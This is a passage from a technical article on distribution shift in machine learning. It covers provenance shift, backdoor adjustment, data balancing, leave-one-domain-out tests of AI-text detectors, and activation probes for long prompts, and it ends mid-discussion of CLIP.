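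In the combined training set, every green digit was between 0 and 4 and every red digit was between 5 and 9. The network learned to use colour first, to rule out five digits, and then shape, to choose among the other five. When shown a green 7, it ruled out the right answer because of the colour and picked a digit from 0 to 4 more or less at random. It did this even though it had learned the shape of a 7, which it needed to tell a red 7 from a red 9.

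This rule makes no errors on the training data or on a random held-out part of the same pool, because neither contains any green 7s. A developer would see about 98% accuracy and have no reason to suspect that the classifier fails on half of the digits it was built to recognise.

### The same effect in photographs and drawings

Banatt and colleagues repeated the experiment on three image collections, with 26 pairs of sources. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. VLCS combines four photograph collections that share five classes. VisDA pairs computer-generated images with real ones. For each pair, the researchers trained the network on images of some of the classes from a substitute source and tested it on images of the same classes from the target source. They then added target images of the remaining classes to the training data. The table shows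 six of the pairs and the averages, for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Collection | Substitute source | Target source | Substitute only | With target images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs | Sketches | 65.4% | 0.4% |
| PACS | Photographs | Paintings | 60.0% | 27.7% |
| PACS | Paintings | Photographs | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| PACS | Average of 12 pairs | | 58.7% | 26.8% |
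| VLCS | LabelMe | Caltech101 | 85.8% | 0.3% |
| VLCS | VOC2007 | LabelMe | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| VLCS | SUN09 | LabelMe | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | Average of 12 pairs | | 76.2% | 36.2% |

Accuracy fell in all 12 PACS pairs and in 11 of the 12 VLCS pairs. The exception was the move from SUN09 to LabelMe, where the added images raised accuracy by 5 points. The VLCS sources are all photographs, so the effect does not require a difference as obvious as colour or drawing style.

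This comparison makes the harm look somewhat larger than it is. A network trained only on the substitute source chooses among the four PACS classes in that source, while the other network chooses among seven, which is harder. A control experiment shows that this difference is not the main cause of the measured harm. Banatt and colleagues again added images of the remaining classes, but from an unrelated third source instead of the target. With paintings as the target, accuracy usually stayed close to its level without any added images, even though the network now chose among seven classes.

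In one exception, adding photographs did some harm when the test images were paintings and the substitute source was cartoons or sketches. Photographs resemble paintings more than cartoons and sketches do, so the network probably treated paintings as photographs and assigned them to the classes for which it had photographs.

Including the remaining classes in both sources did not solve the problem. In the digit example, this would mean adding red pictures of 0 to 4. Red would then no longer indicate particular digits, but green would still indicate 0 to 4, because the training data would still lack target images of the missing classes. Banatt and colleagues found that the harm began to fade once they added about 5% to 20% as many of these target images as there were substitute images. But by then the substitute images were becoming less useful, because the network could learn the classes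 directly from the target images.

Banatt and colleagues also tested seven training methods intended to help networks generalise to new domains. The best was group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Averaged over the 12 PACS pairs, adding the target images lowered accuracy by 31.7 points with standard training and 12.3 with group DRO. The drop was 37.4 points with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every source. They report these drops without the underlying accuracies, so a method could also have a small drop because it was less accurate to begin with. For the photographs-to-sketches pair, accuracy still fell 36 points with group DRO.

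It is unclear why group DRO helps, since the training data contain no target images of the missing classes for it to upweight. The method also requires knowing which source each image came from.

The same situation could easily arise with text, which Banatt and colleagues did not test. A company might train one classifier on emails about refunds and passwords pooled with chat messages about late and damaged parcels. Emails and chats differ in length, greetings and punctuation, so the classifier could learn to rule out "refund" for anything that looks like a chat message. If a customer then asked for a refund by chat, the classifier would pick one of the parcel labels.

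### When the sources differ only in their label rates

Text sources usually have the same labels but in different proportions. The Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), for example, contains sections of clinical notes from two institutions. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used it to train classifiers that detect drug abuse. Of the 2,528 notes from the University of Washington, 41.1% record past or current drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of the 1,877 notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how each site's notes were selected, so it could easily change when a hospital uses the classifier.

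Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call such a change a provenance shift. Let y be the label and z the source, or provenance, of a text. A provenance shift occurs when

P_train(y | z) ≠ P_test(y | z)

A provenance shift changes the proportions of groups, where each group is a combination of source and label. The sources are the same in training and in use, and each source's share of the texts and the overall share of positive labels can also stay the same.

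Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each supply 500 training notes, and 80% of A's notes are positive, compared with 20% of B's. If the rates later swap, half of all notes are still positive and half still come from each hospital, so you couldn't detect the change from either total.

A classifier can pick up the source from features that have nothing to do with the patient, such as an abbreviation or a template. Tan and colleagues describe how such a cue c comes to predict the label:

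P(y | c) = Σ_z P(y | z) · P(z | c)

If 90% of the notes with a certain abbreviation come from hospital A, then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of them are positive. After the swap, the figure is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. The abbreviation identifies hospital A as well as before, but most notes that contain it are now negative.

The source matters most when the rest of the text is ambiguous. For example, a note's wording might be three times as common in positive notes as in negative ones. At hospital A, positive notes outnumber negative ones by four to one, so the odds that the note is positive are 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. At hospital B, where the ratio is reversed, the odds are 3 to 4 and the probability is 43%. A classifier that has learned how both the wording and the hospital relate to the label flags the note at A but not at B. After the swap, it should flag the note at B but not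 at A.

Such a classifier might have the following accuracies (the numbers are invented).

| Group | Accuracy | Share of hospital's notes in training | Share after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| A, negative | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| B, positive | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| B, negative | 95% | 80% | 20% |

At both hospitals, the classifier's accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% before the swap and 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67% after it, although its accuracy within each of the four groups has not changed. The coloured digits are the limiting case, where two of the groups have no training examples and the classifier gets everything in them wrong. Pooling sources with matching label rates does not make the source predict the label.

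### How backdoor adjustment works

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, developed a correction that keeps all of the training data. They borrowed it from research on cause and effect, where a confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its outcome. Age, for example, affects both how much people exercise and how healthy they are. Backdoor adjustment estimates the effect of exercise within each age group and then averages over the groups. In text classification, the source takes the place of age:

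1. Train the classifier on each text together with its source, so that it estimates P(y | x, z), where x is the text.
2. Calculate P(z), the share of the training data that comes from each source.
3. For a new text, have the classifier make a prediction as if the text came from the first source, then as if it came from the next, and so on.
4. Average these predictions, weighting each by the source's share:

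P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

For the ambiguous note, the two predictions are 92% and 43%, and their average is 68%. The classifier now outputs this average whichever hospital the note came from. It requires the sources of the training texts but not the source of a new text.

Averaging would achieve little if the classifier still treated the abbreviation as evidence. Adding the source as an input reduces this problem, because training can then attribute the difference between hospitals to the source instead of to words that reveal it. Landeiro and Culotta used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They represented the source by the number 10 instead of 1 so that the classifier would rely on it more than on such words. Even a small weight on this input then has a large effect, so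 the penalty does little to limit the source's influence.

One study tested backdoor adjustment by predicting whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training set were men, an ordinary classifier treated words such as "makeup" and "bestie" as evidence for Los Angeles. Backdoor adjustment brought the weights of these words close to zero, while words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight.

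When the correlation between gender and city changed greatly between training and test, backdoor adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the correlation did not change, backdoor adjustment was at most about 2 points less accurate. This small loss is expected, since gender helps predict the city as long as the correlation holds.

#### Shifts that nobody created

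Landeiro and Culotta produced these changes by choosing which users to include, but they also found natural ones. One task was to identify a Canadian politician's party from speeches in parliament. Members of the governing party speak differently from the opposition, whichever party is in power. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so language typical of a government indicated a Liberal in the older speeches and a Conservative in the newer ones.

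The researchers trained on the 36th Parliament and gradually added examples from the 39th. With only five examples from the 39th, the best method was to discard data until every combination of party and role was equally common. It beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points, even though it left very little to train on. Once there were 58 examples from the 39th, backdoor adjustment was ahead.

Landeiro and Culotta found smaller changes in tweets by members of the US Congress. The task was again to identify the party, and the confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. They trained classifiers on tweets from late 2013 and tested them on tweets from 2014 to 2016. Ordinary logistic regression had an F1 of 0.785 where the correlation between party and topic had not changed, and 0.64 where it had changed most. Backdoor adjustment did about 8 points better in the worst case.

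#### Where it does not help

Backdoor adjustment depends on accurate source labels. In one Twitter test, it raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 when the recorded genders were correct, but it lost much of this advantage as Landeiro and Culotta made more of the genders wrong.

Adjusting for a variable that barely affects the text can also slightly hurt performance. In a test on Yelp reviews, correcting for the reviewer's gender lowered F1 a little. The reviews contained little information about gender (a classifier trained to predict it reached an F1 of only 0.64), so there was not much of a shortcut to remove.

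### Results on clinical notes

Ding and colleagues applied the method to SHAC. They drew training sets of 2,000 notes in which 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive. In their test sets of 500 notes, they varied these two rates but kept the overall positive rate and each source's share of the notes the same as in training. They used a logistic regression classifier, which took as input either a list of the words in the note or an embedding from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that represents a sentence or passage as one list of numbers.

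The evaluation used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. With Sentence-BERT, scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across the test sets. When positive notes were much more common at MIMIC, relative to Washington, than they had been in training, the adjusted classifier scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the ordinary one. When positive notes were even more concentrated at Washington than in training, the ordinary classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

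The direction matters because the training data already linked Washington to drug abuse. If that link becomes stronger, a classifier that uses it does better than one that ignores it. The adjustment therefore hurts performance slightly if the link holds or strengthens, and helps if the link weakens or reverses.

Larger language models, at least those of 2023, did not remove the need for adjustment. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated the test with embeddings from Llama 2. They plotted AUPRC against the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' positive rates and measured the slope, which is zero if a shift has no effect. On notes with a high overall rate of drug abuse (72%), Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was only slightly more stable without adjustment than a list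 of the words in the note. The absolute slopes were 0.013 for Llama 2, 0.016 for the word list and 0.028 for Sentence-BERT.

The benefit of adjustment also varied between models. At an overall rate of 20%, adjustment reduced the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005, but the improvement for Llama 2 was relatively small. These tests used the language models only to produce embeddings. Fine-tuning a whole model gives it more freedom to learn the source, so these results probably don't carry over directly to fine-tuned models.

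### The 2026 benchmark

Tan and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT-base models on six text datasets in May 2026. They report main results for 18 of the 19 training methods in their toolkit. The methods are recent, but BERT-base is an old model. In three of the datasets, z is a real source, such as the hospital, and in the other three it is an attribute of the text or the patient.

In every training set, about 80% of the examples from one source and about 20% of those from the other had positive labels. The main test set reversed these rates, as in the example of the two hospitals. Half of the examples had positive labels, and half came from each source. The researchers tried 16 combinations of settings for each method, then trained the method five times with the best combination. The table shows accuracy on the main test set for whichever source the classifier did worse on, which Tan and colleagues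 call worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Label | Source or attribute | Standard training | Repeat rare examples | Discard common examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | Institution | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Route of admission | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Original dataset | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 28% | 46% | 51% |
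| MultiNLI | No entailment | Fiction or not | 36% | 56% | 63% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of Black people | 51% | 67% | 72% |

The last two columns show the simplest remedies, discarding examples or repeating them. Both make every combination of source and label equally common, so the source no longer predicts the label. Both beat standard training on all six datasets, and discarding did at least as well as repeating. The gain on SHAC is small, probably because the notes usually state drug abuse fairly plainly.

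The labels were equally common, so guessing would score 50%, and standard training did worse than that on three of the datasets. A classifier that used only the source would score about 20% after the swap. The text apparently provided too little evidence to outweigh the source. For MultiNLI, this may be partly because the classifier combined separate embeddings of the premise and the hypothesis, which makes it harder to compare their wording than when BERT reads both together.

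#### How the more complex methods did

Most of the other methods scored close to standard training. The main exception was LISA, which blends pairs of training examples that have either the same label and different sources or the same source and different labels. It scored 64% on MultiNLI and 67% on CivilComments, but it also balances the data as it chooses the pairs, which may account for much of its success. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data also helped on some datasets, reaching 60% on MultiNLI.

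Group DRO scored 35% on MultiNLI and 52% on CivilComments, about the same as standard training. It had done much better on MultiNLI in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, where each group combined a label with an attribute, but Tan and colleagues used only the sources as groups. In the two-hospital example, the classifier is 88% accurate at each hospital before the swap, so giving more weight to the less accurate hospital corrects nothing. The low accuracy on negative notes from A and positive notes from B appears only when the notes are grouped by both hospital and label.

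For a similar reason, drawing equally from each source is not enough, and the sources also need to have the same label rates. Tan and colleagues drew equally from each source in every training batch, including for standard training, and a comparison without this balancing gave similar results.

Backdoor adjustment did poorly on fine-tuned BERT. Tan and colleagues left it out of their main tables because it was not designed for models trained this way, but they report its scores on five of the datasets. It did better than standard training on MIMIC-SubpopBench (39% against 28%) and HateSpeech (53% against 51%), and worse on the other three, including SHAC (52% against 83%). They tuned standard training but ran backdoor adjustment with default settings, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, although settings alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. They still suggest trying it where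 there is too little data to discard any. Its better results come from logistic regression on fixed features, so it is safer to use there.

#### Predicting the drop

Accuracy before the swap was a poor predictor of accuracy after it. On the three datasets with real sources, five training runs with similar scores on the original mixture had different scores on the swapped one. Training for longer did not help, since accuracy on the swapped data rose slowly or even fell. Tan and colleagues also tried using the swapped test data to choose when to stop training, which a developer could not do in practice. Even then, no version of the classifier came near its accuracy on the original mixture.

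The strength of the shift was a much better predictor of worst-group accuracy. Across a range of test mixtures, the same classifiers' worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as the ratio of positive rates moved away from its training value on a logarithmic scale. A straight line explained 86% to 97% of the variation on these datasets.

This is largely arithmetic, because accuracy on a source is the average of the accuracies on its positive and negative texts, weighted by the share of each. Tan and colleagues made their mixtures by sampling from one dataset, so only those shares changed. A developer can do the same calculation for other positive rates before deployment, but the forecast will be wrong if the hospital also changes how its doctors write notes.

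### What balancing costs and what it requires

Discarding examples until every combination of source and label has equally many wastes more data when the source predicts the label more strongly. In the two-hospital example, A has 400 positive and 100 negative notes, and B has 100 positive and 400 negative. Cutting each group to 100 leaves 400 of the 1,000 notes. If 90% of A's notes and 10% of B's were positive, only 200 would remain. If each label came from only one source, as with the coloured digits, nothing would remain.

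BERT did better with 40% of the benchmark's training data than with all of it, but discarding data is not always worthwhile. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted the sentiment of film reviews with horror as the confounder, the balanced classifier was about 10 points less accurate than the others. Because few of the films were horror films, the shortcut had done little harm, and balancing discarded most of the data.

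A developer can often discard less data by equalising the label rates across sources rather than the sizes of all the groups. In the full SHAC dataset, the smallest group is the 371 positive notes from MIMIC, and cutting every group to that size would leave 1,484 of the 4,405 notes, or 34%. Discarding only about 975 negative MIMIC notes would raise the MIMIC positive rate to the other institution's 41.1%, so the institution would no longer predict the label. This would keep 78% of the data, including every positive note. Repeating rare examples discards nothing, but the classifier may memorise the repeated texts, which could explain why this method did slightly worse in the benchmark.

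Developers can balance training data without predicting how the rates will change or knowing the source of new texts, but they need to know the source of every training text, and they do not always have that information. Banatt and colleagues point out that a difference as small as the day of collection could have the same effect as a difference between datasets. If someone collected most of the positive examples in one week and most of the negative ones in another, and nobody recorded the dates, developers could not balance the examples by week.

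Balancing the groups is also difficult when there are many small sources. With 50 clinics and two labels there are 100 groups, and if the smallest contains three notes, making them all equal leaves only 300 notes. Tan and colleagues expect this difficulty with rare illnesses and medications, and they tested only cases with two sources and two labels. Some confounders, such as how much a patient smokes, have no natural groups. A developer could balance light and heavy smokers, but the amount smoked could still predict the label within each group.

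## Training on several domains and testing on one left out

If every source has the same mix of labels, knowing the source no longer helps a classifier predict the label, and pooling sources might help. A rule that works only for book reviews causes errors on reviews of games and software, so training on all three should favour rules that work for all three. These rules may also be more likely to work on appliance reviews.

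In a leave-one-domain-out test of robustness to new domains, researchers train a classifier on all domains but one and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until each domain has been left out once.

### Variety and quantity

A pool of three domains usually contains about three times as many examples as one domain, so if the pool gives better results, the cause could be the variety or just the extra examples. Separating the two requires comparing training sets of the same size. Suppose there are 3,000 labelled reviews of each of four kinds of product, with the same share of positive reviews for each, and appliances are the domain left out. The accuracies in this example are invented.

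| Training reviews | Total | Accuracy on appliances |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 books | 3,000 | 80% |
| 3,000 games | 3,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 software | 3,000 | 86% |
| 1,000 of each of these three | 3,000 | 84% |
| 3,000 of each of these three | 9,000 | 87% |
| 3,000 appliances | 3,000 | 90% |

Training on a single source gives 80% on average across the three sources, and training on the full pool gives 87%. Mixing the sources while keeping the training set the same size raises the score from 80% to 84%, so variety accounts for 4 of the 7 points. Adding more data with the same variety raises it from 84% to 87%, so quantity accounts for the other 3. Without the fourth row, a researcher might credit variety with all 7 points.

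The advantage of pooling also depends on the baseline. At equal size, the pool beats the average source by 4 points and the worst by 10, but loses to software alone by 2. Developers would do better to use only software reviews if they knew these were the best match for appliances, but they usually don't know this, because they have no labelled appliance reviews to test on. In this example, the main benefit of variety is that developers avoid training only on games, the worst source.

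Compared with the last row, the full pool has a target drop of 3 points.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, ran a leave-one-domain-out test on MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts by people and 27 language models. MAGE covers ten domains, including news articles, restaurant reviews, short stories and scientific writing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on nine domains and tested it on 500 human and 500 machine texts from the tenth. The same language models supplied the machine texts in every domain, so the tenth domain differed from the other nine mainly in topic and type of writing.

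They report AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, and the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. The second measure is closer to actual use, where a false accusation can harm the writer.

| Test data | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains in training | 0.982 | 80.1% |
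| Domain left out, average of ten | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Best result (online arguments) | 0.987 | 86.6% |
| Worst result (XSum news articles) | 0.825 | 27.4% |

The average AUROC fell by only 0.048, but the share of machine texts caught fell by 21 percentage points. The detector tested on online arguments did better than the average for familiar domains, probably because human and machine texts are easier to tell apart there. The individual figures are rough, because 1% of 500 human texts is only five texts and each detector was trained once.

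Training on nine domains was not enough in this test. Shen and colleagues did not train a detector on a single MAGE domain, so the test cannot show whether nine domains were better than one.

#### Confidence as a warning

For each text, the detector outputs a probability that a machine wrote it. If these probabilities moved towards 50% on an unfamiliar domain, a person could check the doubtful cases.

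Of the 10,000 test texts from held-out domains, 99.4% got a probability of being machine-written of at most 5% or at least 95%, but only 69% of these confident predictions were correct. Of the 5,000 human texts, 3,019 got a probability of at least 95%.

A person who checked every text with a probability between 5% and 95% would have checked about 60 texts. This would have caught at most 2% of the errors, because the detector made about 3,080 errors on the other texts.

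Nearly all of the confident errors were human texts that the detector labelled as machine-written. Judging by the published figures, a confident "human" label was right about 97% of the time and a confident "machine" label about 62%. Half of the test texts were machine-written. If only a tenth had been, about 85% of the confident "machine" labels would have been wrong.

A detector can mislabel most human texts and still have an AUROC of 0.934, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a human text gets 96% and a machine text gets 99.9%, the order is right, even though the detector labels both as machine-written. The share of machine texts caught at 1% false alarms can also be high despite such mislabeling, because its threshold is set on human texts from the held-out domain. A developer who kept the usual threshold of 50% would have flagged at least 60% of the human texts.

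The order of the scores also suggests a partial remedy. A developer can raise the threshold using a few hundred texts from the new domain that are known to be written by people, without any machine texts. This would reduce false alarms, but the detector would still miss about 41% of the machine texts on average.

Shen and colleagues tried to improve the ranking itself by training a version of the detector that could adapt to a new domain from ten human and ten machine texts, all labelled. They then averaged its output with that of the original detector, giving the original more weight the further its probability was from 50%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the adapted detector caught 62.5% of machine texts and the combination caught 69.0%. The combination did better than the original on nine of the ten domains. These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared several ways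 of combining the two detectors on the same held-out domains and reported the best.

#### From one benchmark to another

The domains within MAGE share the same language models and collection method. Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, using four benchmarks built by different groups. IntelLabs contains peer reviews of scientific papers. FAID contains student theses and abstracts, some written jointly by a person and a machine. MIRAGE covers five domains and 17 language models, but its training set has only 1,000 texts, half of them human texts polished by GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of machine texts that the detectors caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

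| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

Random guessing would catch 1%, so several of these results are close to chance. The target drops are also large. On FAID, a detector trained on MAGE caught 3.8% of machine texts, compared with 92.4% for one trained on FAID.

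MAGE has by far the most varied training data, with ten domains and 27 language models, yet the MAGE detector did worst on both IntelLabs and FAID. The MIRAGE detector, trained on 1,000 texts, caught 36 points more on IntelLabs. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to say why. For example, some of MAGE's machine texts come from models as old as GPT-2, and the benchmarks differ in whether they label machine-polished human text as machine-written. Varied training data evidently helps little if it lacks whatever is new in the test data.

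The MAGE detector did well on one other collection, HC3, which contains answers that people and ChatGPT gave to questions. It caught 89.6% of the machine texts there, compared with an average of 58.8% on held-out MAGE topics, even though both the topics and the language model had changed. HC3 is presumably an easier test, but the researchers did not train a detector on it, so the target drop is unknown.

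#### Pooling the benchmarks

Next, the researchers trained on three benchmarks together and tested on the fourth. The table shows AUROC for pools that balance different types of text. The first two columns of results come from the single-benchmark detectors. Two of these detectors use RoBERTa-base, and the other two use the larger version.

| Benchmark left out | Average single source | Best single source | Pool, smaller model | Pool, larger model | Trained on that benchmark |
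|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| MAGE | 0.563 | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.610 | 0.982 |
| FAID | 0.808 | 0.920 | 0.779 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| MIRAGE | 0.789 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.868 | 0.976 |

With the larger model, training on the pooled sources averaged 0.826 over the four benchmarks, compared with 0.780 for the average single source and 0.837 for the best one. With the smaller model, pooling averaged only 0.785, so much of its apparent benefit could come from model size.

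Shen and colleagues conclude that more source data does not close the gap, and the table supports this, especially for MAGE, where no pool did much better than guessing. But they did not make the pools the same size as the single sources, so the results cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more data.

Labelled examples from the new domain helped much more. In a separate test on FAID, where the detector classified authorship as human, machine or mixed, accuracy was 93.7% on familiar academic texts and 72.7% on essays from an English exam. Further fine-tuning on a small labelled set of those essays raised accuracy on the essays to 91.5%.

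### Earlier results on text

#### Six definitions of a claim

In *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers to find sentences that make a claim, the central statement of an argument. They used six datasets, including student essays, blog comments and discussions between Wikipedia editors. The table shows macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for claims and for other sentences) for a neural network and for logistic regression with hand-designed features, both of which predate BERT.

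| Training data | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| One other dataset, average | 55.0 | 56.2 |
| One other dataset, best overall | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| All five others | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Random guessing | 49.9 | 49.9 |

Training on the pooled sources worked about as well as training on the best single source, which was a mixture of editorials, parliamentary records and legal texts. The differences between pooled and single-source training were not statistically significant. With pooled training, the neural network scored 3.3 points higher than it did with the average single source, but more than 8 points of the drop remained.

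The average hides large differences between sources. A network trained on a small set of web texts with only 211 claims labelled almost everything as "not a claim" and averaged 49.6, the same as guessing. Pooling avoided this failure. But on four of the six test sets, the network did better with the best single source than with the pool, though the researchers would have had to know which source that was. The largest source, the student essays, was not the best overall, so quantity alone does not explain which sources transferred well.

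The larger amount of training data probably contributed to the network's gain from pooling. In a regression that also accounted for the source and other factors, more training data had a significant positive effect for two of the four neural networks. Daxenberger and colleagues also attribute the networks' better results with pooled data to there being more of it.

The main problem was that the datasets defined claims differently, which adding more domains could not fix. The annotators of the blog comments had marked the single word "Bastard." as a claim, while about half of the claims in a set of short argumentative texts contained the word "should". On those short texts, a rule that labelled every sentence containing "should" as a claim scored 76.1, compared with 62.8 for the pooled network. When the sources define the label differently, a classifier trained on all of them learns a compromise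 that may fit none of them well.

#### Sixteen kinds of product

Product reviews have a more consistent label. In *What's in a Domain?*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) trained a neural network on reviews of 16 kinds of product and tested it on four others. For comparison, they quote earlier results from methods that trained on one kind of product and adapted to another, using whichever source had worked best. They also quote earlier results from a classifier trained on the test domain itself.

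| Method | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best source, first adaptation method | 76.0% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 85.9% |
| Best source, second adaptation method | 72.3% | 78.4% | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| Sixteen pooled domains | 79.6% | 81.2% | 86.3% | 87.2% |
| Trained on the same domain | 82.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% | 87.7% |

The pooled network averaged 83.6%, almost the same as the 83.7% of the classifiers trained on the test domains. This is the most favourable result for pooling among these text experiments. But each domain supplied up to 2,000 reviews, so the pool could be 16 times as large as a single source. The models also differed, since the in-domain results date from 2007. The only difference the paper acknowledges is that its own training data were more diverse. The comparison doesn't show how a pool of 2,000 reviews, 125 from each domain, would have done.

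A more complex network, with separate parts for what the domains share and what is specific to some of them, raised the average by less than 1 point. It helped a little more on a second task, identifying which of 97 languages a text is in. After training on five sources, the ordinary network averaged 92.7% on seven new collections, and the best version of the complex network averaged 94.9%.

### Two comparisons outside text

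#### Facial expressions

Experiments on facial expressions show that a training source can be large without being varied. In *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) used 12 collections of photographs with the same seven labels, such as "happy", "angry" and "neutral". Networks trained on one collection averaged 42.0% on the others. Networks trained on 11 collections averaged 65.6% on the one left out, compared with 76.4% for networks trained and tested on the same collection.

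Most of this gain of almost 24 points came from including one collection, AffectNet, rather than from variety. AffectNet has 227,120 training images, about four times as many as the other 11 collections combined. A network trained on AffectNet alone averaged 63.9% on the other 11, and adding ten more collections raised this average to 67.1%.

Part of the remaining 3 points is due to the number of images rather than their variety, because the ten extra collections usually added about a quarter more images. Suresh and colleagues estimate that accuracy on a new collection is 10.2 points higher with ten times as many training images. At that rate, a quarter more images would add about 1 point, which leaves roughly 2 for variety. This estimate is rough because many of the larger training sets behind the 10.2 points were also more varied.

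A source's quality, or its similarity to the test data, can matter more than its size. A network trained on five pooled collections, which did not include AffectNet, averaged 57.1% on six sets of photographs taken in laboratories. A network trained on one of those five, with less than a fifth of the images, averaged 55.8%.

#### Mental load

In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) examined the variety and quantity of training data separately. They trained networks to tell from signals such as eye movements, pupil size and heart activity whether a person was doing an easy or a hard task. Their 83 participants took a memory test, drove in a simulator or played two video games. Training on more data from the same number of sources had no consistent effect, so they consider quantity an unlikely explanation for the benefit of variety.

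On driving, a network trained on data from every task had an AUROC 0.361 higher than the average network trained on a single other task. This comparison mostly shows the value of having examples from the target domain, because the full training data included other people's driving. Without the target domain in its training data, the classifier failed in some of the applications.

The average result from training on a single source is also a weak baseline when some sources transfer very badly. Networks trained on the memory test lost little performance when applied to the video games, but a great deal when applied to driving. A varied training set can beat that average simply because not all of its data come from a task that transfers badly.

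The researchers also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is 95% confident in a group of predictions but only 45% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.50. With training data from every task, the average gap was 0.06 to 0.11. For networks trained on the memory test, it was 0.09 to 0.14 on the games and 0.48 to 0.54 on driving.

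Oppelt and colleagues suggest using calibration as an indicator of risk on new domains, since it got worse wherever AUROC fell. But measuring calibration requires labels from the new domain, and a developer who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. As with the text detectors, a developer could not have detected the problem from the confidence scores alone.

### From short texts to long ones

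A domain can also be missing from the training data because including it takes a lot of resources. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built classifiers to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers use the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes these anyway, so the classifiers add very little computation.

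Classifiers trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones. The simplest designs score each token and flag the prompt if the average score is above zero, so in a long prompt the harmless tokens can outweigh a harmful request. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = +0.2, so the classifier flags it. With the same request in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (20 × 5 − 9,980)/10,000 ≈ −0.99, so the classifier misses it.

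One remedy is to add long prompts to the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that this was possible, but training then took more than ten times the resources for similar results, because the activations of long texts take up so much memory. They therefore kept training on short prompts and changed how the classifier combines the scores. One new design uses the highest token score instead of the average. In the example, this gives both prompts a score of +5, however much harmless text surrounds the request.

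This design was more accurate on long prompts than the earlier designs. It worked because the researchers knew what would change in use and could design for it. Unlike an average, a maximum is more likely to cause a false alarm as a harmless prompt gets longer, because each additional token is another chance for a high score. Long harmless prompts are therefore as important in the test data as long harmful ones, even if neither kind is in the training data.

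## Removing a whole style of image from the pretraining data

Shen and colleagues left news articles out of their detector's fine-tuning data, but RoBERTa's pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of news. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to filter the pretraining data and train a new model from scratch, and the clearest experiment of this kind used images.

### Why CLIP looked robust

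CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web and the text that came with them. Training makes an image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the same batch. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and T is a small constant, training raises the probability

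p_i = exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T)

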